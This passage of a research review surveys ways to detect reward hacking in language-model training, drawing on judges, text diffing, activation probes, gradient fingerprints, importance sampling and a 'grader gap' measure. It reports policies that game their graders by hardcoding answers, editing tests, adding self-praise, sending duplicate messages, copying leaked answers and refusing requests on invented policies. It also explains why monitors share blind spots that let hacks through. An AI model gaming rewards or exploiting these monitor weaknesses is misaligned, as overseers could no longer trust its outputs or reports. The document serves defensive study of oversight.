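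Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, found separately that models detect reward hacks better when they can compare sessions, even if the sessions have no time order. Their test set had 517 programming sessions, 249 of them free of hacks. A model wrote the sessions and three software engineers checked them. GPT-5.2, the best of the six models tested, had an F1 score (which penalises both missed hacks and false alarms) of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single sessions but missed many hacks, and its score rose 34 points when it judged them in groups of ten.

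The models also identified hacks better when most outputs in the group contained no hacks. If a model receives only the latest top-scored outputs, nearly all of them may share the same shortcut, and the model is less likely to detect it. The model's batch should also include the earlier top-scored outputs and random outputs that reviewers need for comparison.

### The right date with the wrong name

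The CHERRL detectors also had to name the mechanism, and several dated the onset well while describing the shortcut loosely or wrongly.

| Planted shortcut | Loose or wrong label | Closer label |
|---|---|---|
| "Feel free" closing (HealthBench) | "Length inflation": CHERRL agent with Qwen3.5-plus, 5 steps early | "Feel free to ask" boilerplate: Claude Code with Sonnet, 2 steps late |
| Polite closing (HealthBench) | "Verbosity inflation": CHERRL agent with Qwen3.5-397B, 15 steps late | Conversational close: Claude Code with Sonnet, exact |
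| Self-praise (HealthBench) | "Format template": CHERRL agent with Qwen3.5-397B, 1 step early | Self-praise sentence at the end: Claude Code with Opus, 10 steps early |
| "Empower" and related words (VerInstruct) | "Length optimization": Claude Code with Haiku, 34 steps late | Repeated "empower" phrases: CHERRL agent with Qwen3.5-397B, 41 steps late |

A language model can misidentify a shortcut but still correctly identify when it spread, because several features change together. If answers grow longer as they pick up a closing phrase such as "feel free", either feature shows when the change happened. But repairing the reward requires identifying the right feature. A length penalty would leave "feel free" in place, since the phrase adds only a few words, and would penalize thorough answers.

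The evidence in an alert can be more useful than its label. The agent that reported "length inflation" cited the "feel free" pattern as evidence, so a person who read the quotations could have quickly corrected the label. Deshpande and colleagues' results suggest that such corrections matter most for hacks that depend on intent or context, such as misuse of tools or manipulation of style. The models usually named tampering with tests correctly, with match scores of 0.6 to 0.95, but their scores for these other hacks were between 0 and 0.4.

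*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to name more exactly what a reward model favours. A model proposes features, and counterfactual edits test the proposals and filter out those that fail this test. From 50 pairs of responses, the method produced six candidate mechanisms, including polished or prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The researchers then had GPT-4o insert such a feature into rejected responses without improving them, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better response. This repair only works if the feature is named specifically enough for GPT-4o to write it into a text.

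### Models that flag and people who decide

In the *EvilGenie* benchmark, coding agents worked on 154 hard programming problems. Each agent's folder contained some of the tests and the script that ran them, so the agent could hardcode answers or edit the tests. Model judges read the final programs, a script checked for changes to the test files, and held-out tests caught programs that worked only on the visible cases. If any of these flagged a solution, a person decided whether it was reward hacking.

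Reviewers confirmed 12 hacks among 308 submissions from two of the agents. GPT-5 missed two of them (16.7%) and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other submissions. With only 12 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere between 2% and 48%. It could also be higher, because reviewers only spot-checked the unflagged programs and so probably missed any hack that escaped every detector. The researchers compare these figures with those of METR, an independent evaluator, which found the same miss rate but a 4.6% false-positive rate on more complex tasks.

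Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when hacking is rare. If 1% of a checkpoint's 1,920 outputs are hacks, a judge with GPT-5's error rates catches 16 of the 19 and also flags 19 outputs that aren't hacks. A person then has 35 outputs to read, which takes under two hours at three minutes each. At METR's false-positive rate, the judge wrongly flags 87, and reading all the flagged outputs takes about five hours.

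Held-out tests were less reliable than the judges. In three cases, an incomplete solution by Claude Code passed both the visible and the held-out tests. Some agents hardcoded answers but still failed the visible tests, so a team that inspects only passing programs would miss those attempts.

### Describing how two sets of texts differ

Using a judge requires some idea of what reward hacking looks like. Other methods look for any differences between two sets of texts, so they are suited to finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet.

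Counting words is the simplest approach. *What's the Difference?* (2025) searches for patterns of tokens (words or pieces of words) that occur systematically more often in one set of texts than in another, and links each pattern to the texts that contain it. This method should find "feel free" easily, but it would often miss self-praise that the policy words differently every time.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts and had a language model list how the two answers to each prompt differed in meaning. They then grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". On 500 new prompts, a judge measured how often the described behaviour appeared and how often the hypothesis pointed to the correct model.

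They compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. Here the features come from a second model that reads the texts, so they serve as automatic tags for those texts, as in the earlier *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The two methods were about equally accurate. The autoencoder tended to pick out particular symbols, while the language model described the behaviour behind them.

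Both methods detected that a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Both missed the main change in a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was female, because the assumption never appeared explicitly in its answers to the prompts used. Kempf and colleagues conclude that people still need to verify important hypotheses by hand. They compared finished models, but the methods would work the same way on answers that the checkpoints from steps 200 and 400 give to a fixed set of prompts.

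In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of method to a real training run. The policy, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned to play the negotiation game Diplomacy over 25 training steps. The researchers used one pipeline to summarise each game, then each step's games, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 how behaviour was changing. They used the other to look for autoencoder features that rose or fell as training progressed, and to group related ones.

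Three experts, who didn't know which method had produced each hypothesis, rated 90% of the summariser's hypotheses and 85% of those from grouped features as helpful. The researchers then checked whether each hypothesis helped model judges tell which of two short excerpts came from later in training. Only 21% of the summariser's hypotheses did, compared with 90% of those from grouped features. The excerpts were 250 tokens long, which put the summariser at a disadvantage because its hypotheses often concerned strategy over a whole game. Still, the experts' approval was a poor guide to whether a hypothesis would help anyone recognise the change.

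In a second study with 32 people, results varied widely. Knowing that the policy had taken up imperial role-play raised accuracy by 35 percentage points. A hypothesis about switching languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because some excerpts contained no example of switching.

The grouped-feature pipeline also revealed a reward hack. The policy earned 0.02 points per message, and it had begun to send duplicates. The duplication had spread to diary entries, which earned nothing, much as Anthropic's notes to "the reviewer" had spread to places where they brought no reward. A text search confirmed both kinds of duplicate.

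### Dividing the work

These results suggest leaving the counting and searching to machines and the naming to people, with a check on each.

| Task | Who does it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Count known signs in all 1,920 outputs | A script, or a model if the wording varies | A person reads some flagged and some unflagged outputs |
| Compare winners with earlier winners and random outputs | An agent, which must quote its evidence | Each hypothesis has to hold on outputs the agent hasn't read |
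| Name a new shortcut and define it | A person | A second person applies the definition |
| Find out whether it raises the reward | A script deletes it and rescores the output | A person judges whether the answer got worse |
| Date the onset | An agent | A person reads the outputs around that date |

People should read their own 15 winners before they see the agent's list. Otherwise they are likely to look for what the agent listed, and their reading adds little. A team can also borrow Yan and colleagues' test, in which a reader who knows the hypothesis sees 40 pairs of outputs, each with one from early in training and one from late, and picks the late one. About 20 correct answers would mean the hypothesis is useless, while 27 or more would be unlikely by chance.

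A model's counts need correcting for its errors. If it wrongly flags a share f of clean outputs and misses a share m of hacks, then

true prevalence = (share flagged − f) / (1 − m − f)

With GPT-5's error rates from *EvilGenie*, a rise in flags from 2% to 6% means a rise in prevalence from 1.2% to 6.1%, so hacking has grown about fivefold while flags have only tripled. The formula assumes the error rates stay the same throughout the run, which is doubtful if the policy's hacks become subtler. People therefore need to label a fresh sample now and then.

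That sample should include unflagged outputs, but a random sample of them is weak evidence. If a person reads 60 of about 1,900 unflagged outputs and finds no hacks, roughly 95 of the 1,900 could still be hacks. Taking the 60 from the highest-reward outputs that were not flagged makes more sense, because an undetected shortcut that earns high reward should be several times as common there.

### Shared blind spots

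A shortcut often earns reward because the training judge doesn't recognise it as one. If a similar model audits the run, it may miss the shortcut too, and its clean report would then be very weak evidence that the run is free of reward hacking.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller judges to imitate a 120-billion-parameter gold judge, then trained policies against the smaller judges. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy learned a trick that also fooled the gold judge. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declared its refusal appropriate. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, this policy beat the baseline model's answers about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models.

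The gold judge's instructions already included a rule against outputs designed to win high scores. The run looked successful from the two judges' scores alone, and the researchers discovered the trick by reading the outputs.

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten open-weight judges made errors on the same pairs of answers. If the average correlation between the errors of n judges is ρ, the judges carry about as much information as

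n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.21, ten judges were worth about 3.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4. They were right on 91 to 93% of pairs, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Researchers had already warned of this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mistakes are more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company, so switching companies may not help much. Deshpande and colleagues found that their three best detectors agreed with one another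 (a kappa of 0.81) about as well as a single model agreed with itself over three runs (0.80).

Using a different type of judge won't necessarily solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another class of automated judge and finds that their errors are correlated. Some of these errors may be disagreements with the human labels rather than clear mistakes.

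*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that judges that grade against written criteria fail mostly by accepting too much, which is the mistake that lets a shortcut through. A stronger judge makes fewer of these mistakes, but they are of the same kinds. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as their strong one, with nearly the same mix of causes. *Rubric Dropout* treats its stronger judge, which comes from a different model family, as the best available estimate of quality, not as the truth.

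One reply is that an auditor has an easier task than the training judge, because it only has to notice that answers have changed, not score them. Comparing outputs with the starting model's should have quickly exposed Liu and colleagues' policy, because refusals had replaced stories. CHERRL supports this reply less than it seems to. The agent found shortcuts that a judge from its own model family was rewarding, but Wang and colleagues had instructed the judge to reward them, so the experiment can't show whether an auditor would share the judge's natural blind spots.

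Mixing models of different strength is a better-supported answer. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five weaker judges to six frontier ones doubled the independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of three frontier judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%). An audit team may do better to read the outputs on which the strong and weak judges disagree than to count votes.

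Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement avoid the problem. A script that counts refusals or repeated phrases will count them however persuasive the output is. People have blind spots too, though different ones from models. For example, Ziegler and colleagues' labellers approved of copied summaries.

Without such checks, a low rate of detected hacking is weak evidence of clean training. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training, while an automated grader set their reward to zero. The training may well have been clean, but the rate would also stay low if the policy had learned hacks that the grader doesn't recognise.

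Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. For reward hacking, the most useful examples are human-confirmed hacks that the training judge scored highly. A team can hide 20 or 30 of them in the auditor's batches. If the auditor catches 95% of hacks in general but only half of these, it is missing many of the hacks it was meant to find.

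## Do other signals warn earlier?

People and model judges both read text, so a hack that leaves no trace in the text can escape both. Other signals come from training statistics, the model's internal activity, or tests that try to provoke the behaviour. In published experiments, two of these signals appeared before visible hacking, but one relied on labels from late in the same run, and the other needed examples of the exploits it was meant to predict. Most of the others detect hacking only once it is common. None of these studies compared its signal with having people read the top-scored outputs of the same run, so nobody has shown directly which warns earlier.

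### Distance from the starting policy

A team can estimate the KL divergence from the starting policy without labels by sampling outputs and comparing each one's probability under the current and starting policies. The plain average of the log ratio of these probabilities is noisy and can be negative, although a true KL divergence can't. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the average of half the squared log ratio, which is never negative but is a good approximation only while the two policies are close.

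KL divergence rises whether training changes the model for better or worse. In the worked example with a 1.5-point shortcut, by η = 2 the shortcut is in 17% of all outputs and 92% of the top 1%. The KL divergence is then 2.33 nats, of which 2 come from the general shift towards better answers and only 0.33 from the shortcut. A chart of KL divergence would therefore look much the same without the shortcut.

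KL divergence is more useful if the team knows the value at which the gold metric peaked in an earlier run. Even then it is a rough guide, because the peak moves when the reward model or its training data changes.

### Disagreement among reward models

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same preference data, changing only the random seed. If the models give an output the scores r₁ to r₅, with mean r̄, their disagreement is the variance

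(1/5) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

The models should agree on outputs like those in their training data. When the policy starts writing outputs unlike that data, the models have to extrapolate and may disagree.

The five reward models' disagreement almost tripled while a policy with 1.4 billion parameters trained for 3,000 steps on their average score. When a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, disagreement started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5. The reward models had 44 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers don't report when disagreement began to rise relative to the gold metric's peak, so the lead time is unknown.

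They wanted to prevent over-optimisation rather than warn of it, so they also tried subtracting the disagreement from the reward. This reduced over-optimisation, but disagreement then rose by only about 20% in the runs with wrong labels. Training against disagreement therefore makes it much less useful as a warning.

A more basic problem is that reward models trained on the same data share its faults. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers approved of copied sentences, and five reward models trained on those labels would probably all have given copied sentences high scores. Disagreement between models may be most useful for choosing extra outputs to read, such as those with a high average score but a wide spread across models.

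### Gradient fingerprints

Two outputs can look equally well reasoned when only one of them depends on a leaked answer. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, try to separate such outputs by how the model would have to change to make each one more likely. Their method, GRIFT, has four steps:

1. Pick the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, and attach a small set of adjustable parameters to each.
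2. For each output, calculate the gradient of −log p(output | prompt) with respect to those parameters.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random projection, and scale it to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters, and have an expert label the 16 outputs nearest each centre as hacks or honest work.

The method then scores every other output based on its distance from the two centres. It needs the model's weights and 32 labelled examples. The researchers report that it takes 2.8 minutes per output, so 60 outputs would take nearly three hours, about as long as a person needs to read them.

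The researchers tested GRIFT on maths and programming problems with the answer hidden in the prompt, and on multiple-choice logic questions that a model can guess. In the maths and programming problems, they found the hacks by replacing the hidden answer with a wrong one. If the model's answer became wrong too, it had been copying. GRIFT's F1 score was around 80% on the programming and logic tasks. A Qwen2.5 model with 32 or 72 billion parameters, reading the same reasoning, scored about 10% on programming and 40% on logic. The researchers don't present these scores as the best a model could achieve by reading the reasoning.

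They also compared GRIFT with TRACE, a method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). TRACE cuts the model's reasoning short at several points and forces an answer each time, because a model using a shortcut can often earn the reward after very little reasoning. It needs no labelled examples, and the paper reports that it can find unknown loopholes during training. TRACE's F1 score was about 60% on the same programming and logic tasks.

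Wang, Pham and colleagues describe GRIFT as effective at detecting early hacking, and on the maths problems it worked before hacking became dominant at step 20. But hacks already made up about 20% of one cluster and 64% of the other at step 5, the first checkpoint in their breakdown of the clusters. This shows that GRIFT can recognise hacks that are hard to see in the text, but not that it can forecast them.

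The clustering method would probably struggle to detect a rare shortcut. It always makes two clusters, and its accuracy fell once more than 90% of outputs were hacks, because the clustering favours groups of similar size. If only 1% of outputs were hacks, the two clusters would probably reflect some other difference. The labels can also be wrong. On the programming problems, GPT-5.3 stood in for the expert and judged 94 to 100% of its sample from the cleaner cluster to be honest, but the true share was 55 to 59%, according to the test with wrong answers.

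### Monitoring activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each word. The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They then used sparse autoencoders to turn the activations into features, and trained linear classifiers on these features to tell the two versions apart. They averaged the classifiers' results over words and layers to estimate the probability that each answer was a hack.

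The monitor also worked on models trained on a mixture of hacks and non-hacks. When only 5% of the examples were hacks, its F1 score was between 76 and 91%. But the researchers used GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers as the ground truth, so the test can't show that the monitor catches hacks a reader would miss.

This signal comes early in a single answer, not early in training, and its timing depends on the model. In Llama it was strongest near the start of the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor based on the signal could interrupt a bad answer, but building one requires a model that already hacks. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* extends the approach to agents and concludes that activations alone are not enough there, because hacking also depends on what the environment allows.

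Beigi and colleagues tracked activations through training. They asked each checkpoint direct questions and recorded its activations just before it answered. For each of the three abilities they studied, they took the average activations behind strong answers at step 200 and subtracted the average behind weak ones. They then measured how far the activations of earlier checkpoints had moved in the resulting direction.

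The signal for explaining an exploit appeared around step 96. That was 4 steps before the gold metric peaked, 7 steps before the policy could explain an exploit when asked, and 68 steps before sustained hacking. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected coding ability, so the signals contribute to the hacking.

However, nobody could have raised this warning at step 96, because the directions came from labels at step 200, when hacking was widespread. A team could reuse the directions in its next run, but would first have to check that they still work there.

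A monitor from November 2026 avoids that problem. It uses the approach from *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), which compresses the activations of a middle layer into a few numbers at each word. A network learns to choose these numbers so that their values at one word predict their values at the next, so they summarise where the output is heading and drop most other detail. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built such a monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model without using any model-written hacks. After reinforcement learning had made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor detected it in a later checkpoint and located the point in an output where the model moved from solving the problem to exploiting the test.

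This is encouraging because a team can build the monitor before it has seen a hack. But the later checkpoint was already hacking when the monitor flagged it, so the result doesn't show that the monitor can warn of hacking before it starts.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) describes an internal state that precedes the hack. The researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponds to a task going badly, again without any examples of hacking. The signal rose with the number of failed attempts mentioned in the prompt, but not with an irrelevant number, the seconds a test had taken. Experiments that changed activations along this direction linked it causally to hacking. This fits the idea that many shortcuts are fallbacks for tasks the policy can't do. It also suggests that reviewers should read outputs in which the policy has already failed several times.

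Other attempts to predict misbehaviour from activations have had poor results. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* reports that probes could identify the subject of the prompt almost perfectly from a model's activations. The best probe for what the model would do next was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common behaviour. In five of six tests, probes trained on one subject didn't help on another. A probe's score might therefore rise during training because of a change in the tasks rather than in the policy.

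### When reading the output is enough

A small arithmetic experiment shows that a probe can contribute little. A researcher trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to add and subtract strings of numbers. A bug planted in the checker made it also accept the answer obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus.

The model never found this loophole by itself. The researcher then put the wrong but accepted number in the prompt, added an example of copying it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the number every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

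A linear probe separated hacks from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random hack above a random honest answer, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt identified every hack, and anyone reading the outputs would have noticed the copying. The probe's AUC was only 0.565 before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful.

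The result applies most clearly to hacks that are easy to see in the output and tasks whose true answer is easy to compute. The researcher also tried to produce a better-disguised hack by requiring at least four lines of working, but the model learned to do the sums instead of hacking, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This doesn't show that disguised hacks never arise, because the experiment used one small model on one task, with a single run of each version.

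GRIFT's maths experiment is a counterexample. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to use an answer hidden in the prompt while writing reasoning that looked sound. Reading the reasoning detected this poorly in the early steps, when the 72-billion-parameter judge's F1 score was at most 43%. Changing the hidden answer exposed the copying without access to activations. Reviewers can use the same test, but only if they already suspect that a prompt gives something away.

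### Sampling rare exploits on purpose

If a policy uses an exploit once in 25,000 outputs, a team would need about that many samples to expect one case. Importance sampling is meant to estimate such rates with far fewer. The team pushes the model towards the exploit, counts how often it succeeds, and then corrects the estimate for the push.

EleutherAI, a research group, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 26 kinds of coding exploit. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on solutions that use the exploits, with no reasoning attached. When this "donor" then reasoned before answering, it often reasoned about exploiting the checker. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the model under study and let it continue. The estimated exploit rate is the average of

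(1 if the exploit succeeds, otherwise 0) × p(opening) / q(opening)

where p is the opening's probability under the model being studied and q is its probability under the donor. Suppose an opening leads to an exploit 4% of the time, but the studied model is 1,000 times less likely than the donor to write it. The estimate is 0.04/1,000, or one in 25,000.

The researchers compared the estimates with direct counts from successive checkpoints:

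| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Counted exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first and third estimates are too low by a factor of about 100,000. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the true rate rose. One estimate is 140%, which is impossible for a probability, because a few samples with enormous weights can dominate the average.

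The early estimates are too low because the donor's openings contained reasoning about exploits from the start, while 62.5% of the 56 real exploits at checkpoint 15 came with apparently innocent reasoning that used no exploit-related words. The first hacks by Beigi and colleagues' policy likewise came with arguments that they were correct solutions.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The researchers trained the model on some kinds of exploit. They used only the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints to predict which other kinds it would come to use in more than 10% of outputs. The AUC was 0.90 with the shorter of two early windows and 1.00 with the longer. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave AUCs of only 0.27 and 0.52, so the donor's more natural wording mattered.

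EleutherAI warns that this test was too easy. It covered six cases in which an exploit took hold and ten in which it didn't, giving 60 pairs to rank. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a control model that had never trained on exploits. Only 12 of the 60 pairs compared exploits within the same trained model, which is the comparison a team would need. The models were also trained to imitate examples, so the method has yet to be tested in reinforcement learning.

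The method did give some signal before hacking was visible. For four of the more complicated exploits, its estimates were above zero from the first checkpoint, while ordinary sampling found no cases before checkpoint 25. But these estimates were as erratic as the others, and the team has to know about an exploit to train a donor on it. Deng and colleagues' forecasts before training have a similar limitation, because they need a detector for the hack.

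### Siding with the grader

A policy can also develop a general tendency to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency across several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

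The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader rewards a particular way of writing Python loops, called a list comprehension, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. Both copies then write code, and the grader gap is

(share of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (share when the grader doesn't)

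If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, even if it often uses comprehensions, because it uses them equally often in both copies. A model that follows the user's preference has a negative gap.

The gap generally grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones when the documents set the grader against either the user or OpenAI's leadership. It stayed small when they set two other authorities against each other. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that the task required.

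To check the method, the researchers measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The method therefore responds to hacking, but a moderate gap is not alarming by itself, so a team should look for growth between checkpoints.

The tendency to please the grader could grow for a long time while the top-scored outputs still look fine. On most prompts the grader rewards roughly what the user wants, so a policy that tries to please the grader writes the same answer as one that tries to help, and a reviewer can't tell them apart from the text. On prompts where the two goals conflict, pleasing the grader earns more reward, so training strengthens the tendency. If such prompts are rare, the fixed prompt set may not include any.

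Good behaviour can even hide the tendency. A model may keep its promises because it has guessed that someone is grading honesty, and reviewers would rightly judge those outputs honest. They would see the tendency only when the grader changed or the model concluded that nobody was checking.

Reviewers can reveal some of this by adding prompts in which the user's request openly conflicts with what a grader rewards. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones. A late checkpoint answered 4. Such prompts are easy to write, but a model that shows no reward hacking on them is only weak evidence of good behavior, because models may distrust claims in a prompt. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning.

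The grader gap isn't a direct warning of reward hacking either. A model can learn one narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without generally taking its grader into account. The researchers didn't compare the gap's growth with the start of hacking or with a fall in quality, so the gap has no measured lead time.

### The signals compared

The last row of the table covers reading the top-scored outputs, for comparison.

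| Signal | What it needs | Earliest demonstrated warning | Does it tell a person what is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Outputs and their probabilities under both policies | None | No |
| Reward-model disagreement | Preference data and several reward models | None, although it rises during training | No, but it can select outputs to read |
| Gradient fingerprints | Model weights and 32 labelled outputs | None: hacks were already common | Partly: it groups similar outputs |
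| Wilhelm and colleagues' activation monitor | Activations from a model trained to hack | During an answer, not earlier in training | No |
| Beigi and colleagues' activation directions | A fixed set of solutions and labels from step 200 | 68 steps before sustained hacking and 4 before the gold peak, but only in hindsight | Partly: the policy can explain an exploit |
| Qu's activation monitor | Activations from an earlier checkpoint | None: the later checkpoint was already hacking | Partly: it locates the change within an output |
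| Importance sampling | Examples of each exploit and a donor model | Before ordinary sampling found a case, for four exploits | Yes, for exploits the team already knows |
| Grader gap | Two fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint | Grew across checkpoints, with no hacking onset for comparison | No: it measures a general tendency |
| Reading top-scored outputs | Saved outputs and reviewers' time | Not tested with people. In one CHERRL run, the shortcut was common among high-scoring outputs about 130 steps before the reference onset | Yes, if the hack is visible in the output |

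## What should follow a warning?

Before changing the run in response to any warning, the team should check whether the suspected shortcut appears in new samples, how common it is, whether it raises the proxy reward, and whether the outputs that contain it are worse.

### Confirming and counting

The outputs that raised the suspicion can't confirm it, because reviewers found the pattern in them. The team should sample new outputs from the same checkpoint, including some for prompts outside the fixed set, and have reviewers count how often the shortcut appears in a shuffled mix of highest-reward and random outputs. Suppose it appears in 12 of 60 highest-reward outputs and 3 of 60 random ones. The 95% intervals are roughly 12 to 32% and 2 to 14%, so the shortcut could appear in anywhere from one in 50 to one in seven ordinary outputs. If a script can recognise the shortcut, running it on all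 1,920 outputs narrows that range.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar investigation of a commercial model. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff who checked its verbal tics found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time. When mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, staff found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with those words.

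This comparison led OpenAI to the right reward, but it can't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score, because the reward may have favored a playful style that often included goblins. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) warns against relying on such comparisons for this reason.

### The removal test

In a hypothetical example, reviewers suspect that a closing claim such as "this answer covers everything" raises the reward. They take 20 new outputs that end this way and make two edited copies of each, one without the closing claim and one without a different unimportant sentence of about the same length. The training judge scores every version four times, and people who don't know the scores rate the answers from 1 to 5.

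| Version | Mean proxy reward | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 3.8 |
| Without the closing claim | 0.79 | 3.8 |
| Without another sentence | 0.88 | 3.7 |

Deleting the claim lowers the reward by 0.11. Deleting any sentence seems to lower it by about 0.02, so the claim itself adds about 0.09. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.08 across the 20 outputs, the 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.13. Deleting the claim doesn't lower the ratings, so the claim looks like a shortcut. If the ratings had also fallen, the claim would probably have been a useful summary that deserved the reward.

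The original outputs need new scores too, because luck inflated the first ones.

Some features, such as a warm tone, can't just be cut out, so a language model has to rewrite the output without them. The rewrite will usually change other things too. Suppose a warm answer with a few typos scores 0.86, where the warmth adds 0.10 and the typos subtract 0.04. If the model makes the tone neutral and also fixes the typos, the score falls to 0.80, and the warmth appears to add only 0.06.

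Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. The model turns the neutral version warm again, which gives 0.90 because the typos stay fixed, and the team compares the two rewrites:

effect = r(rewritten twice, feature restored) − r(rewritten once, feature removed)

Here the difference is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, the correct answer. They prove that the average of these differences is unbiased if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the reward. Neither condition will hold exactly, so a team should read some of the rewrites, especially to check that the second rewrite didn't make the answer warmer than the original.

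It's also worth adding the feature to outputs that lack it. The two effects can differ a lot, and the effect of adding the feature is a better guide to how much the policy could still gain by using the shortcut more widely.

The removal test alone doesn't show how much quality has suffered. A closing claim may be harmless in itself but let a careless answer score higher than a careful one. The team should compare the gold metric for whole outputs that use the shortcut with that for other outputs on the same prompts. With 20 pairs and ratings that typically differ by 1 point, this comparison could easily miss a loss of half a point, so the team would need a larger sample before relying on a finding of no difference.

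### Changing what the policy learns from

Once the team has confirmed a shortcut, it can drop the flagged outputs from training, give them no reward, or penalise them. To see how these options differ in GRPO, suppose the 16 outputs for one prompt consist of two honest passes, two hacks that also pass, and 12 failures. A pass gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0. The table shows each output's reward minus the group's average.

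| Treatment of the two hacks | Honest pass | Hack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Drop them | +0.86 | No update | −0.14 |
| Give them 0 | +0.88 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Give them −1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

Dropping the hacks from training avoids reinforcing them but doesn't discourage them. Setting their reward to 0 makes them no better than failures. Penalizing them makes them much worse than failures, but it also penalizes any honest output that the detector flags by mistake.

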